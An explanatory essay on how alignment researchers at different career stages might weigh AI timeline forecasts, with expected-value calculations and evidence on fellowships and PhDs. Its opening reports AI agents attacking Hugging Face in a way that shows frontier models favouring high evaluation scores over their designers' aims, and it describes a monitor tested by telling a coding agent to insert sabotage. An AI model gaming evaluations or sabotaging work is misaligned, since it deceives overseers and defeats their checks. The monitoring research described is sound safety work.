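# Matching alignment researchers to AI timelines by career stage and comparative advantage

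## The proposal to divide alignment research by timeline

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and to find out when they don't. In 2026, for example, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the attack showed frontier models' tendency to put scoring well on an evaluation ahead of what their designers want.

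Much of the field's worry, though, concerns systems that don't exist yet. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance because it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or because it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He thinks this is the threshold that matters for planning, because crossing it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

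A timeline is the time left until transformative AI. Nobody knows how long that is, so a timeline is most useful when stated as a probability distribution over years, which gives the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2028, by 2035, and so on.

Two research projects show why timing matters. In the first, a team builds a monitor for today's coding agents. A second model reads each command an agent issues and scores how suspicious it is, and a human reviews the commands with the highest scores. To test the monitor, the team tells an agent to slip sabotage into ordinary work, then counts how many attempts the monitor catches at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle. A company might have the monitor running within a year.

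The other project is a mathematical theory of agents. Its researchers want to know what it means for a system to have a goal, and under what conditions a system that can rewrite itself or build a successor would keep that goal or continue to accept human correction. They need good definitions before they can prove theorems, and theorems before anyone can check whether a real trained network satisfies the assumptions. This work could plausibly take ten years.

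If transformative AI arrives in three years, the company will have its monitor and the theorists will have only partial results. If it arrives in fifteen, the monitor will probably fit models that nobody runs any more, while the theory may have had time to influence how companies build the new ones. The monitor is near-term work, meaning research that people intend to use within about three years on systems like today's. The theory is a long-timeline bet, meaning a research or training plan that is useful only if transformative AI is many years away. The definition includes training because a doctorate can be a long-timeline bet whatever its subject. Ord's list of activities that bring benefits only after a number of years includes completing a PhD, founding a research field, making a major career change and training promising students.

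One proposal is to divide alignment research by people's positions. Students, academics and others whose best work is years away would take on more of the research that depends on long timelines, and experienced people near the frontier AI companies would take on more of the urgent work.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Dividing research by timeline is useful mainly because the timeline is uncertain. Three sets of forecasts from 2026 show the range. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains personal forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records at predicting world events. Ord's essay gives his own probability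 distribution. A forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An "automated coder": an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, if it happens before 2100 |
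| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Some of the distance between 2028 and 2050 comes from the choice of event. A company could have an automated coder and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, and the panel's definition asks for superiority in law, accounting and every other desk job as well. The panel's 2050 also depends on its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 at all. Multiplying that through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year lies somewhere after 2050. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from two questions.)

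The wording of a survey question can alone shift a forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, covers a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey's forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

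In November 2026, the forecasters with the earliest timelines revised them again. The largest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027. Roughly, this is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

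These are different milestones from April's automated coder, so the two sets of dates can't be compared directly. Lifland did give old and new dates for the same milestone, the superhuman researcher. His median was about 2030 and is now 2027, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz himself thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

Outsiders can't check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The same month, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in the pace of progress, as Mother Jones reported. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real ones. By his reading of the companies' figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks that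 take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (the second number includes his own upward adjustment). Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

The late forecasts have a poor recent record too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. For example, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to discount the panel's 2050 forecast, but a weaker one if Naam is right, because the panel underestimated progress on a benchmark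 and its 2050 forecast is about real occupations.

The early dates are also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down, transformative AI will come later than those forecasts imply, and a student planning a career needs to plan for the actual date.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

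In his Forethought essay, Ord responds to this kind of spread by saying that people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and hold a broad distribution. One of his arguments is that well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of them see the matter more clearly than she does, even though a peer would do so half the time.

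His other argument is that the well-known members of each camp have broad distributions themselves. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, which predates the November update, Kokotajlo, a leading figure on the short side, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. People who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, but Kokotajlo's range was much wider. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger group, with about half of the variation in expert forecasts, across all its questions, coming from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

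The argument from peers depends on the people involved being peers. Someone at METR who has read the evidence that Anthropic redacted knows more than a doctoral student who hasn't, so the student has reason to move towards the better-informed view. But access to that evidence seems not to have settled much. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

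The early forecasters' own record is also a reason to keep forecasts broad. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in August, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions gave a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%. The August distribution was too narrow if METR is right, and if METR is wrong, the November forecasts have moved a long way because of one bad number. Either would be a reason to put more probability in the tails. Forecasters who expect later timelines should widen their ranges too, given how far off the panel's experts were on software tasks.

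A broad distribution still supports definite conclusions. Ord puts about a one-in-five chance on transformative AI within five years, which is far too high to ignore, but most of his probability is on later dates.

### Same forecast, different work

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a frontier AI company and a seventeen-year-old student who is good at mathematics both accept Ord's distribution. If transformative AI comes in three years, the engineer can change what her company deploys before then, while the student will be partway through a first degree. If it comes in fifteen, the student could be running a research group, and much of the engineer's present advantage may have gone. Ord points out that the leading companies could be different even by 2035, for instance because a bubble had burst.

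The engineer and the student differ in leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular timeline is correct. The engineer has most of her leverage in short timelines, while the student has most of hers in long ones. If each weighs the probability of a timeline by what she could achieve in it, they can choose different work even when they agree on the probabilities.

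They also differ in comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if her ability at it, relative to her ability at another task, is greater than other people's, even if she is worse than they are at both. So the engineer might do more good by leaving the theory to the student, even if the engineer is the better theorist.

The proposal is that two people can assign the same probability to every timeline and still be right to prepare for different ones. Someone with a job at a frontier AI company, or an important post in government, should give more of her effort to the case where transformative AI comes very soon, and someone still at school should give more of hers to the case where it comes late. Nobody has to ignore the other timelines, and the proposal leaves open how many people the field needs to prepare for each case.

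Although the proposal has young people prepare for longer timelines, it gives them no reason to think those timelines more likely, because being seventeen is no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The engineer and the student should want the same odds on a bet that it arrives before 2030. A student who starts a long course of training accepts that she may finish too late, and enrolling should not change how likely she thinks that is. Ord compares officials who pick whichever credible timeline suits them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

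The same distinction limits what an observer can infer about people's timelines from the work they choose. A field can be full of doctoral students without expecting a long wait for transformative AI, and a safety team working on next month's model may well think that transformative AI is twenty years away.

Forecasts still matter to the choice. The student's plan makes sense because Ord's distribution puts a large share of the probability on the years when she would be productive. If she adopted the November view of Lifland and colleagues, that share would shrink, and near-term work she could do only moderately well might become the better option. If she and the engineer were both certain of a 2027 timeline, their age difference would give neither a reason to start a ten-year project.

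## How one researcher can weigh several timelines

A person choosing between research plans can write this reasoning as a sum. She estimates what a plan would achieve if transformative AI arrived at each of several dates, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that date, and adds the results:

V(plan) = Σₜ P(t) × L(t) × Q(plan, t)

Here t is a timeline she is considering, P(t) is its probability, and L(t) is the leverage of each unit of good work in that timeline. Q(plan, t) is how much good work she would have done in time if she followed the plan. The best plan is the one with the largest total.

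Q is the part that depends on the researcher. For example, a seventeen-year-old's Q for 2029 is close to zero under any plan. Only the ratios between plans matter, so she can measure her output in any unit and set leverage to 1 in whichever timeline is convenient.

Writers divide these factors differently, so borrowing their estimates can lead to double counting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy given a timeline, which is already L multiplied by Q.

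### Kidd's procedure

Ryan Kidd, who gives advice to people entering AI safety research, described a simpler version in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). "Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option that gives the largest value, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, plays the part of transformative AI. Kidd had seen many newcomers adopt short timelines and drop everything for research that might pay off quickly, although they often lacked the skills to add much to it. He tells them to do the following:

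1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each of those three plans would lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the largest product.

The third step covers both leverage and output. Kidd also tells people to revisit the exercise often and not to skew the probabilities towards a plan they already prefer.

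Kidd's dates need updating, because they were roughly four, nine and nineteen years away when he wrote, and 2027 is now about to begin. Keeping the same distances from today would give about 2031, 2036 and 2046, but that would leave out 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher if nobody deliberately slows development. Even in 2023, one reader who put most of his probability on the next five years asked why Kidd hadn't chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that his dates were a default spread that reflected opinion in the community, and that people were free to choose others.

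It works better to divide the future into periods, cutting at the points where the person's plans would turn out differently. For a student considering a doctorate that ends around 2031, the end of that year is a natural first cut. Ord's figures imply roughly 20% for the period through 2031, 30% for 2032–2038 and 50% for later years. Periods also remove an ambiguity in Kidd's first step, where 2032 has to stand for the years around it because hardly anyone thinks AGI is likely to arrive in exactly that year.

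She'll need to update the probabilities as well. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after deciding that his model's 70% and nearly 90% were too confident. By November his team expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. A student who had used his August numbers would therefore have to redo the exercise, though she would still have reason to keep her distribution broad.

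Suppose she uses Ord's probabilities, sets leverage to 1 throughout, and scores three plans. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | AI arrives by end of 2031 (20%) | 2032–2038 (30%) | After 2038 (50%) | Kidd's product | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a research job now, on near-term work | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Doctorate, then applied research | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Long theoretical programme | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

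Each plan is the best one for one of the periods. Kidd's fourth step multiplies each plan's score in that period alone by the period's probability, so it selects the theoretical programme. Summing each plan's weighted scores across all the periods puts the programme last. Kidd's step doesn't account for the doctorate being nearly as good as the programme if AI comes late and far better if it comes in the 2030s.

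The product also depends on where she divides the periods. If she split the last period into two with a 25% probability each, the theory's product would fall from 4.5 to 2.25, almost level with the doctorate, though nothing about the world or her abilities had changed. The full sum would stay the same. Kidd's shortcut is safe when each plan is nearly worthless outside its own timeline and the periods are about equally probable. Otherwise it's worth filling in the whole table, which takes nine estimates instead of three.

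### What a delay costs

Many long-timeline bets involve giving up some years of work now in the expectation of doing better work later. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calculated the effect of a six-year delay using probabilities from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its users gave a 9% chance that a question about AGI had already resolved, and a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away. If AGI hadn't arrived yet, the chance that it still wouldn't have arrived after the delay was therefore 41/91, or 45%. Assuming that work done after AGI is worth nothing, a six-year delay keeps 45% of a career's value, so it is worthwhile if it makes the later work more than 91/41, or about 2.2, times as valuable.

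Strictly, the 45% is the chance that any time will be left after the delay. That is the right number for a project that produces all its value at once, but it can be too high for a career that produces some value every year. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly seven years, the chance of having time left after a six-year delay would be 100%, but six-sevenths of the useful years would be gone.

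In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord does a similar calculation for writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and a year or more for people to read it and act on it. On his distribution, there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with unlimited time. It's still the better choice if, before that discount, it was worth over 25% more than the quick alternative. After his earlier book, *The Precipice*, Ord had thought there was no time for another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option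 is often several times better than the next.

Lawsen and Ord reach different answers mainly because they use different probabilities. Kokotajlo's distribution, from before the November update, gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts arrives in the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next. On that distribution, a project that matures in January 2033 would keep 37% of its value, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good as the alternative to justify the delay. For a similar delay of five or six years, the project would have to be 2.2 times as good on the 2023 Metaculus forecast and 1.25 times as good on Ord's view.

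Lawsen concluded that timelines shouldn't affect the decision about a PhD much, because personal fit (how well someone's abilities and temperament suit the work) can change its value by more than timelines do. Tristan Cook suggested in a reply that shorter timelines should still raise the level of fit at which a PhD becomes worthwhile. These positions are compatible, and the factors above show who each applies to. Someone whose work would be ten times as valuable after a doctorate should do one on any of the three forecasts, while someone whose work would be one and a half times as valuable should do one only on Ord's. A PhD also isn't purely a delay, since doctoral students publish research.

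All of these calculations set leverage to 1 in every timeline. Benjamin Todd objected to this in the discussion under Lawsen's post. The AI safety community was growing quickly, and he estimated that doing a year of community-building work one year earlier would make that work 10–20% more valuable. Compounded over Lawsen's six years, that is a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. The delay would then have to improve later work by 3.9 to 6.6 times, compared with 2.2 times in Lawsen's calculation.

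Lawsen accepted the effect but thought other omissions had the opposite effect. People working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. A research lead, who generates ideas and directs others, may become more effective as the field fills with junior people who need direction. A PhD mostly removes the least experienced years of a career, when a person would have produced least, and leaves the experienced years where they were. Todd agreed that work can gain value as AGI gets closer. Neither quantified the net effect.

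### Levin's master's degree

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin gives an example in which leverage determines the better choice. Someone is choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's in public policy that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable through 2036, after which the rest of the person's record would matter more.

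Levin first treats a median as a deadline. If transformative AI comes at the end of 2033, she has seven years of work without the degree or five with it, and the options tie because 5 × 1.4 = 7. But this calculation gives no value to the years after the median, which hold half of the probability. It also makes one year look far more likely than it is. Lawsen's Metaculus question had a median of July 2027, yet Metaculus users gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive during 2027. When Levin replaces the single date with a distribution over four-year periods, the degree wins by a small margin.

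Levin then replaces the probability that transformative AI arrives in each period with the share of important decisions that people will make in that period. He does this because policy workers have their effect by influencing decisions, and the important ones may come some time before or after any technical milestone. He takes the shares from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

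Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage, weighting work before 2029 by three and work after 2036 by one-third. After rescaling to 100%, the four shares are about 44, 24, 19 and 13%. He calls this a distribution of decision importance adjusted for leverage. The table shows the two plans before and after the adjustment, without the rescaling.

| Period | Job now | Master's first | Leverage | Job now, adjusted | Master's first, adjusted |
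|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | | 103 | 76 |

Before the adjustment the master's wins by 103 to 100. Afterwards it loses heavily.

We can use the same figures to find when the job becomes a better choice than the degree. Work after 2036 is worth the same under both plans, so we can leave it out. The degree then gives 1.4 × 45 = 63, and the job gives 15m + 45, where m is the leverage of work before 2029 relative to work in 2029–2036. These are equal when m = 1.2, so the job is better if early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work.

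Levin warns that his multipliers of 3 and 1/3 may be completely wrong. They come from an internal 2024 survey on a slightly different question. This decision depends heavily on the 3 and not at all on the 1/3, and people who think early work is only slightly more valuable could choose a multiplier above or below 1.2.

When m is near 1, the result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. With no extra leverage, the degree breaks even if it adds 33% to her yearly impact, so someone who guessed 30% where Levin guessed 40% would get the opposite answer. The degree also becomes the worse choice if just over two percentage points of importance move from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029. Few people can estimate the effect of a degree, or the timing of history's most important decisions, that precisely.

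At m = 3 the conclusion is more robust, because the degree would have to double her yearly impact to break even. If its 40% benefit lasted beyond 2036 and work in those later years kept its full weight, the break-even value of m would rise to about 2.3, which is still below 3. Someone who agrees with Levin about leverage can therefore be fairly confident about skipping the degree, even with poor estimates of everything else.

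Whether m exceeds 1.2 depends on the work and who does it. In its note on leverage, Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is fully automated by 2027. Someone trying to prevent a takeover would then need to achieve a risk reduction 1.3 to 1.5 times as large in the 2027 case to have equal leverage in both, and about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large for m to reach 1.2. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have more leverage in short timelines, but that doesn't describe a graduate choosing between an entry-level job and a master's. For people trying to improve the future if there is no takeover, Forethought thinks leverage is probably highest when AI is more than ten years away, which could put m below 1. It describes these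 estimates as rough.

Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's. He suspects that the field as a whole may already divide its effort roughly as his adjusted distribution implies. He thinks research aimed at long timelines is a worse choice than the degree, because the researcher has to guess how AI will develop years ahead, whereas a graduate can apply the degree to whatever situation arises.

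### Plans that can change

A researcher learns more every year and can change her plan in response, which the plans described so far don't allow for. One reader of Kidd's post proposed comparing policies, where a policy sets out what she does until 2027, what she does next if AGI hasn't come by then, and so on.

The difference can be large enough to reverse an answer. Take Levin's graduate again and give early work no extra leverage, the case in which the master's beat the job by 63 to 60 over the years to 2036. She has a further option, which is to take the job in January 2027 and decide at the end of 2028 whether to study in 2029 and 2030. Suppose that by then she can tell which of two equally likely situations she is in. In one, 40 of the 45 points of importance between 2029 and 2036 fall in the first four years. In the other, only 10 do. (The average is 25, as in Levin's figures.)

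In the first situation she keeps the job, since two years of study would lose her too many points, and she collects all 45 points. In the second she enrols and gets 7 points from 2031–2032 and 49 from the four years after that, or 56 in all. The average of 45 and 56 is 50.5, and her first two years in the job add 15, so waiting gives her 65.5 points, more than either of the fixed plans.

The two situations are invented, and the gain depends on her learning something by the end of 2028. The person who enrols at once also has some flexibility, since Lawsen notes that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, so a student whose timelines shorten can leave. But he also points out that if her timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch, whereas a person who prepared for an early arrival can still change course when it doesn't happen. That favours acting as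 though timelines were somewhat shorter than they are.

Her choice of plan also affects how much she learns. Kidd's second step requires her to imagine being certain of a date. Another of Kidd's readers pointed out that someone who does this will see no value in a plan that would teach her more about timelines or her own ability. A student who has never tried research doesn't know her Q for any plan that involves it. A summer research project would give her a better estimate before she commits five years to a doctorate.

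Some people use a simpler rule and explore for a fixed fraction of the time available before committing. One commenter on Kidd's post used 1/e, about 37%, which comes from a classic problem about when to stop searching and choose. A median of fifteen years to dangerous AGI gave him five or six years to explore. Counting the time he had already spent as a software engineer left him about three years, and also counting his computer science degree left him less than one. The rule treats the median as a deadline, and his answer depended on when he decided exploration had begun.

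After the November forecasts, Mowshowitz criticised plans that would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also plans that assume this timing and have no fallback if events take longer. Few fixed plans would avoid both problems, but a policy can if it begins with work that is useful within months and includes a date for reconsidering longer training.

### Work after the threshold

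Lawsen counted work done after AGI as worth nothing to keep the calculation simple, though he said he thought this assumption was very unlikely to be true. If such work instead keeps a fraction w of its value, then by his figures a six-year delay preserves (41 + 50w)/91 of the total. With w at a quarter, that is 59%, and later work has to be 1.7 times as valuable to justify the delay. With w at a half, the figures are 73% and 1.4 times.

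The right value of w depends on which event the forecast describes. According to Levin's summary, Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but places 60% of decision importance after 2032. On that view, much useful work remains once AI can do research. The disruption Ord expects would make w smaller.

For alignment research, w could be close to zero or quite high. A method for keeping AI under control is useless after a takeover, but it could matter a lot if it is ready after companies have automated their research and before they have handed over important decisions. Even then, a human researcher's version would add less if AI systems had developed the same method themselves, as they might. Anyone using the formula should therefore choose a threshold close to the point where her own work would stop mattering. If she uses an earlier milestone,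 such as the automated coder, and sets w to zero, she will undervalue every plan that takes time.

### Blending plans

The formula ranks plans by their average result and does not account for how much the result varies. In the table of three plans, the doctorate has a higher average than the job, 6.3 against 5.3, but it achieves almost nothing if AI arrives by the end of 2031. Someone who would hate to have contributed nothing may prefer the job, which never scores below 4.

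Kidd allows for a researcher weighing several timelines, and the "~" in his title, meaning "approximately", refers to this. He suggests that a risk-averse person could combine elements of her plans so that she has some impact in each timeline, or could set a minimum for what she would achieve if AGI came in 2027. Some near-term projects would also prepare her for long-timeline research better than others, and she would give up little by choosing one of those.

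The student arguably shouldn't be risk-averse here at all. If the aim is to make catastrophe less likely, a given reduction in risk is worth the same whoever achieves it, and many other people already work on the timelines her plan neglects. Taking the job to be sure of having some impact would reduce her expected contribution by a sixth. She has a better reason to blend if the first months of near-term work would teach her more than later ones, or if she trusts her scores too little to treat 6.3 as better than 5.3.

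Motivation can matter too. One of Kidd's readers imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact in a long timeline as in a short one, but who thinks the short one is seven times as likely. By the formula, she should prepare for the long timeline, but she would then be working every day on an assumption she considers improbable. The reader thought the strain might make her less productive. Losing an eighth of her output would cancel the advantage of preparing for the long timeline.

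## What researchers can produce at each career stage

The formula requires an estimate of how much good work a researcher would have done by each date, but many people give only a single number of years, her productivity horizon, which is the time she needs before a plan yields its main results. "Main results" can mean her first useful piece of work, the research she directs once she can lead others, or what she achieves at the height of her influence, and these may be ten years apart. Someone who rejects a PhD because it takes five years is counting the time until she could lead research, although a doctoral student may well publish something useful in her second year. The claim that newcomers can contribute within four months refers to a first paper, since hardly anyone can direct a research group by then.

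| Starting point | First useful result | Able to lead research | Greatest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, two years from graduating | 1–3 years | About 7 years | 12 years or more |
| First-year PhD student | 1–2 years | About 5 years | 10 years or more |
| Software engineer moving into alignment | 3–12 months | 3–6 years, if her job lets her test her own ideas | About 10 years |
| Senior researcher | Weeks or months | Now, or in a year or two if she comes from another field | Now or soon |

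These are rough estimates. The times to a first result are based mostly on fellowships that aim for a paper within three to six months. The times to leading research start from the five years that Gleave, Ortega and McGowan allow for learning it. The times to greatest influence start from Benjamin Todd's example of an official who has spent ten years working her way up in government.

The engineer will probably produce something useful before the doctoral student does. It is much less clear whether the engineer will also lead research sooner, and most of the argument about PhDs is over that question.

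### How soon newcomers contribute

Research fellowships pay newcomers to work with an experienced mentor for a few months, and their records are some of the best evidence on first results. Anthropic's fellowship now lasts four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Anthropic originally offered six months of support and aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, but that cohort had only 10 to 15 places. The 65% figure may be lower because fellows now have less time, because the programme has grown, or because recent papers aren't out yet.

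Published papers aren't always useful, but one fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes the method as a key component of the safeguards it deployed for its ASL-3 safety level. Anthropic picked this example from its own programme, but it shows that a newcomer's work can quickly affect a frontier company's safeguards.

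MATS, a fellowship of about twelve weeks that matches newcomers with mentors across the field, has data over a longer period. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed alumni on whether they had published anything since the programme (MATS, 2026). The table pools the cohorts because each has between 4 and 20 respondents.

| MATS cohorts | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference |
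|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.1 (earliest) | 20 | 85% | 50% |
| 6.0–7.1 | 53 | 74% | 36% |
| 8.0–8.1 (latest) | 33 | 36% | 18% |

About a third of the most recent fellows had already published, as had most of those who started a cohort or two earlier. The table isn't a reliable growth curve, because the rows contain different people and the alumni from early cohorts who still answer surveys are probably the ones who stayed in research. MATS says its respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Its employment figures are harder to use, because the table puts at least 83% of every cohort at AI safety organisations while the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more.

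An earlier survey shows how much non-response can matter. Richards (2024) reported that 49% of respondents from the first four MATS programmes were working or interning on alignment or control, and that another 29% were doing alignment research independently. But only 72 alumni, or 46%, responded. The share of all alumni working or interning on alignment or control could therefore be anywhere from 22%, if none of the non-respondents were doing so, to 76%, if all of them were.

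More recently, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, warns against expecting a rate this high from other fellowships, because MATS is prestigious and short or remote programmes may place fewer people.

Selection is a further problem, even where everyone replies. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort and about 120 received offers, and many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Those accepted might have published soon anyway. None of the output figures includes a comparison group of applicants who narrowly missed a place, so they show how fast strong entrants can produce something but not how much the fellowship helped.

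They also give little evidence of who can lead. In MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman summarised 23 interviews from late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations told him that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

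### Gleave's case for the PhD

The essay by Gleave and colleagues mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who enjoyed his own PhD and thinks that people entering AI safety undervalue the degree. His claim is narrower than it may sound. He thinks a PhD is a poor choice for most roles in the field, and that someone who wants to become very good at carrying out experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team. He recommends the PhD as the default for people who want to become research leads, whose distinctive skill is generating and choosing research ideas. His argument has four premises:

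1. Research leads are scarce, and more of them would speed up progress considerably.
2. It typically takes around five years to learn the skill.
3. Mentors make the learning much faster, because they can judge in one meeting an idea that would take six months to test.
4. The alternatives to a PhD usually provide less mentoring, or less freedom to try out ideas.

The interviews at MATS mostly support him on scarcity. Organisations have plenty of talented junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them. They now most want to hire people who execute quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations expect people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the execution. This is a forecast by a small number of employers, and MATS hasn't formally checked how its 2024 report on the same subject held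 up. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also lists research managers among the hardest people to find, and a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so a shortage of supervisors isn't quite the same as a shortage of people with ideas. The shortage therefore gives some students a reason to learn management.

The five years are Gleave's estimate from experience. One reader with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience replied that doctoral students practise developing and evaluating research programmes, but for less than 1% of their working time. If that is typical, the five years may reflect the length of the degree more than the difficulty of the skill, and someone who practised it deliberately could learn it sooner. The leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by a researcher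 who quit a doctorate in Germany. Their example shows that leading research at a frontier company doesn't require a PhD, but not that most people could do without one or that these two learned any faster.

A researcher who has to work on an idea for six months to find out whether it was good will get feedback on about ten ideas in five years. If she proposes an idea every week to someone with good judgement, she will get feedback on around 250. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, and a student might learn her supervisor's mistakes along with his insights. To counter this, Gleave suggests learning to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students, until her own views start to differ from her adviser's.

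The former student in Germany thinks PhDs often have slow feedback. A project takes months or years, and the student learns only much later whether it was published or used. In the meantime, she may meet weekly with a supervisor who isn't an expert on her topic. Weekly meetings are more frequent than the minimum Gleave suggests for most people, which is an hour every other week. The two disagree about how often a supervisor can judge the student's idea. Both think a great mentor matters more than the type of institution, so a student can learn more by asking a supervisor's current students what the meetings are like than by comparing PhDs with jobs in general.

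Gleave also concedes that a typical PhD teaches students how to predict whether a project will work, but very little about how to judge whether it matters for safety. He suggests they make up for this with safety workshops, internships and time in offices shared with safety researchers.

His fourth premise is the most disputed. He argues that independent researchers usually have no mentor and get discouraged working alone, although this matters less in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, where experiments give quick results. Engineers in industry often work on an agenda set by managers, and the non-profits often have fixed agendas too, with staff too junior to mentor well. He adds that most research leads in industry seem to have PhDs. That may partly reflect whom the companies hired years ago.

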